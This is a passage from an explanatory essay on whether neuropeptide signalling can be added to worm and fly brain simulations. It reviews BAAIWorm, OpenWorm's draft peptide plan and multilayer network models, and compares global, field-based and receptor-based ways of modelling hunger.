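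## Putting the missing parts back

A modeller who wants evidence of sentience to carry over from a fly to a simulation doesn't have to add every missing part, because the argument against transfer depends on whether the model has the machinery behind a particular marker. If the marker is accepting bitter food only when very hungry, the model needs a state that lasts for hours, changes how the brain weighs tastes, and has the same kind of causes as the fly's hunger. Much of the work beyond wiring has been on the worm, and it has added more detail to neurons and bodies than to slow signals.

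### A detailed worm without peptides

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues introduced BAAIWorm, which connects a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model includes 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, so the voltage can differ from one part of a neuron to another. The neurons have 14 types of ion channel and connect through both synapses and gap junctions. The body has 96 muscles, and what it senses as it moves feeds back into the neurons.

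The neurons' shapes and connections come from experiments. Zhao's team checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against recordings and assigned the others values based on neurons with similar functions. They set the synapses' properties by fitting, without strictly requiring them to match the known transmitters.

The team then compared the correlations between neurons' activity in the model with those in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical difference of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the model was fitted to reproduce recorded activity, this error mostly measures how well the fitting worked. The simulated worm also crawled towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag, and removing its synapses or gap junctions impaired its forward movement.

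BAAIWorm therefore restores several of the parts that Shiu and colleagues left out of their fly model. But Zanichelli's team, which includes Shiu, wrote in September 2025 that no worm simulation accounted for neuropeptides. Among other recent worm models, *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* joins the complete connectome to seven modules for processes such as muscle activity, posture and feedback from the body. *CeDNe* stores the peptide map alongside the wiring, but its simulations of how signals pass along chains of neurons don't use peptides.

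### Adding a second network

Two recent studies treat modulators as a second network laid over the synapses. In *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling*, Sunil, Benali and Moutuou (2026) first estimate how easily a signal could travel through the wiring between any two neurons. They count every possible route, but divide a route's weight by about 165 for each extra step. They then sort 54,035 peptide links by whether the wiring also joins the same two neurons.

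About 13 percent of the peptide links have no counterpart in the wiring. Sunil's team argues that these links support survival, partly because the CAN neurons, which the worm needs to live, have so many of them. But CAN has no chemical synapses, so its peptide links would almost certainly fall in this group anyway. The comparison also uses two fixed maps and does not simulate peptide release.

Kulkarni, Lynn and colleagues (2025) simulate changing activity in *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers*. They give each neuron two switches, one in the synaptic network and one in the extrasynaptic network. Each switch is either +1 or −1 and tends to match the switches it is linked to, including the neuron's other switch, while random noise disturbs the match. In tests on artificial networks, coupling a sparse network to a denser one kept the sparse network ordered at noise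 levels that would normally have disrupted it.

This suggests one way a dense peptide network might stabilise activity in a sparser synaptic one, but the model is too abstract to show that this happens in a worm. Every link pushes the neurons it connects towards the same state, so the model has no inhibition, and both networks change at the same speed. The links come from maps of the worm, but the researchers vary the noise level and the coupling between the two networks.

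### A plan for simulating peptides

OpenWorm, an open-source project that began building a virtual worm in 2011, makes a much more concrete proposal in *DD006* (2026). The proposal would add 31,479 links from the peptide map of Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues to an existing simulation of all 302 neurons. It dates from February 2026, and OpenWorm's roadmap (2026), written five days later, lists it as a draft.

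In the plan, a neuron releases a peptide when its calcium rises above a threshold. The peptide becomes weaker with distance and clears with a time constant of 10 to 100 seconds. Its effect on a receiving neuron follows

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=k_{\text{on}}C(1-R)-k_{\text{off}}R,\qquad g_{\text{eff}}=g\,(1+mR)$$

where $C$ is the peptide's concentration at the neuron and $R$ is the fraction of receptors that are active. The rates $k_{\text{on}}$ and $k_{\text{off}}$ set how fast receptors switch on and off. The normal conductance of an ion channel is $g$, and $m$ sets how much the active receptors change it.

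The map supplies the links, but most of the other values are assumptions. The plan starts with the same receptor rates for every link, and whether a peptide excites or inhibits is often a guess. The plan also gives two values for $k_{\text{on}}$ that differ by a factor of a thousand. With $k_{\text{off}}$ at 0.1 per second, a peptide at 50 nM activates a third of the receptors at the higher value and 0.05 percent at the lower one. At the lower value, most peptides in the model would have almost no effect.

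OpenWorm proposes to test the model against the worm signalling atlas. The team would run the simulation with and without peptides, and compare the difference with the measured difference between normal worms and worms without UNC-31. The model would pass if the correlation between the two sets of differences was above 0.3, so it could pass while accounting for as little as 9 percent of the variation. Losing UNC-31 also weakens ordinary synapses, so even a model that simulated peptides perfectly might match poorly. The test would be fairer if the run without peptides also had weaker synapses.

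The plan leaves out monoamines, peptides from the gut and any variable for how recently the worm has eaten. A peptide with a time constant of 100 seconds falls to 0.2 percent of its starting level within about ten minutes, so for hunger to last for hours, something has to keep track of the last meal and replenish the peptide.

### What nobody has measured yet

Besides the shortage of electrical measurements, Zanichelli and colleagues list several basic gaps in what we know about the worm. Maps often miss gap junctions, and whole-brain recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, and it isn't clear how much this matters for a simulation.

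For the fly, researchers have complete wiring maps but little information about the molecules at each synapse. They can record tens of thousands of the brain's roughly 139,000 neurons at once. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals in animals like the fly.

One proposed remedy is expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue until a light microscope can show details normally too small to see. Researchers can label particular proteins in the same tissue, such as receptors and ion channels, so a map could show where these are as well as the synapses. A version for worms can enlarge the tissue up to 20 times and resolve details of about 25 nanometres, but the worm's tough outer layer often keeps the labels out. Even a perfect map would come from a dead animal, so it couldn't show how much peptide a hungry animal releases.

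Another proposal is to stimulate every neuron in the worm and record how the others respond. Haspel and colleagues suggested this in 2023 and expected it to take thousands of hours of experiments. The recordings could reveal how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, including effects that don't pass through synapses. To capture the effects of hunger, researchers would have to repeat the measurements in fed and hungry worms.

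Recording without stimulation seems less promising for long-lasting states. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli's team estimates that predicting 180 time steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Two minutes is still much shorter than an average bout of dwelling.

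Zanichelli's team would combine these methods in the same individual animals, starting with worms, flies and larval zebrafish. If the recordings come from one animal and the wiring from another, a modeller can't tell whether a mismatch comes from a missing signal or from a difference between the animals. Datasets that combine structure and activity from one individual are still extremely rare.

### Three ways to make a simulated fly hungry

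Even with better data, a modeller would have to choose how to represent a modulator. It could be one number for the whole brain, a chemical field that varies from place to place, or a set of receptors with their own chemistry. The following example uses invented values to show the difference this choice makes.

Suppose sugar raises the voltage of a feeding neuron by 9 mV and a bitter taste lowers it by 10 mV. The neuron needs a rise of 7 mV to fire. Together the two tastes lower its voltage by 1 mV, so a fed fly rejects the mixture, although a very hungry fly should accept it.

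**One global number.** Let hunger be a number $h$ that starts at 0 after a meal and rises towards 1 with a time constant of three hours. If $h$ simply strengthens every synapse by the same factor, the fly will never accept the mixture, because the bitter signal grows along with the sugar signal. The modeller has to give the two pathways different sensitivities. For example, $h$ could strengthen the sugar signal by up to half and weaken the bitter signal by up to half:

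$$9(1+0.5h)-10(1-0.5h)=-1+9.5h$$

This exceeds 7 mV when $h$ is above 0.84, so the fly starts accepting the mixture about five and a half hours after its last meal. A single number can therefore produce a state that lasts, varies in strength and changes how the fly weighs good against bad. But the modeller chose the sensitivities, and real neurons may need many different ones. *Brain-wide bidirectional neuropeptide modulation of individual neuron classes regulates a developmental decision* (2022) reports that peptides modulate individual neuron classes in both directions.

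A model can represent hunger as a diffusing field, in which certain neurons release a peptide whose concentration falls with distance. If it falls exponentially with a length constant of 20 micrometres, which OpenWorm assumes for mid-range peptides, a neuron 10 micrometres from the source is exposed to 61 percent of the concentration there, and one 60 micrometres away to 5 percent. Hunger could then change one taste pathway and barely affect another. But if the peptide circulates as a hormone, its concentration may be nearly the same throughout the body, and a single number would represent it just as well.

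**Receptor chemistry.** Modelling peptide concentration alone doesn't explain why two neighbouring neurons respond differently to the same peptide. A model with receptors might give the sugar pathway a receptor that excites its neurons and the bitter pathway a receptor that inhibits them. The response can also level off as the peptide level rises. If a receptor is half active at 100 nM, doubling the peptide to 200 nM raises the active fraction from 50 to only 67 percent. Severe hunger may therefore differ less from moderate hunger than the peptide level suggests. OpenWorm decided against modelling the chemical reactions inside each neuron for now, because they would add about 200,000 variables and most of the reaction rates are unknown.

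The three versions might behave identically in an ordinary feeding test, but they differ in which experiments a modeller could reproduce without adding anything by hand.

| Experiment | Global number | Field | Field with receptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed the fly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove some of the neurons that release the peptide | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the receptor from one type of neuron | No | No | Yes |
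| Give a drug that competes for the receptor | No | No | Yes |

### How much chemistry is enough

Someone who thinks affect requires only a state with the general properties that Anderson and Adolphs describe might accept the global number as affect. This standard is very weak, since a video game character with a hunger meter could meet it. They could also require the number to arise from the simulated brain's own activity, but then they would already be requiring part of the mechanism.

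Chalmers's argument needs each simulated neuron to respond as the original would in every situation. A global number doesn't meet this requirement if neurons respond differently to the same peptide. The field with receptors could meet it without the reactions inside the cell, if leaving them out never changes how a neuron responds. Cao's view is more demanding, because a molecule may do several jobs at once and a simplified receptor equation captures only one of them.

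For Seth, none of the three would be enough, because the simulated fly would still have no living body to maintain. Adding peptides therefore weakens the argument against transfer mainly for people who think the brain's organisation matters at a level finer than its wiring but coarser than its molecules.

### Matching the output without the mechanism

Fitting a model to recordings makes it harder to tell whether the model has the right organisation. A model without modulators can match recordings from an animal that has them, because fitting can adjust other parameters to make up for the missing modulators. Zanichelli's team calls a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

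The worm's connection from AFD to AIY shows how this could happen. AFD excites AIY with peptides, although its glutamate can inhibit AIY. If a model's synapse signs are free parameters, this synapse could end up excitatory. AIY would then respond correctly in normal conditions, but the model could not reproduce the effect of removing the peptides, because it doesn't include them.

A model of hunger could also produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism, as the digital sphinx does. A modeller could fit one set of synaptic weights to fed flies and another to hungry flies, then switch between them after a few hours. The simulated fly would start accepting bitter food at the right time, but nothing in the model would have made it gradually hungrier during those hours.

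Including peptides doesn't remove this problem. Where OpenWorm doesn't know whether a peptide excites or inhibits, it plans to try both and see which better matches worms that lack the peptide. It then plans to judge the finished model by whether it reproduces at least three such mutants to within 30 percent. If it uses the same mutants for both steps, the second isn't an independent test. It would be better to set all the model's values using some mutants, then test whether it predicts the behaviour of others, both fed and hungry.
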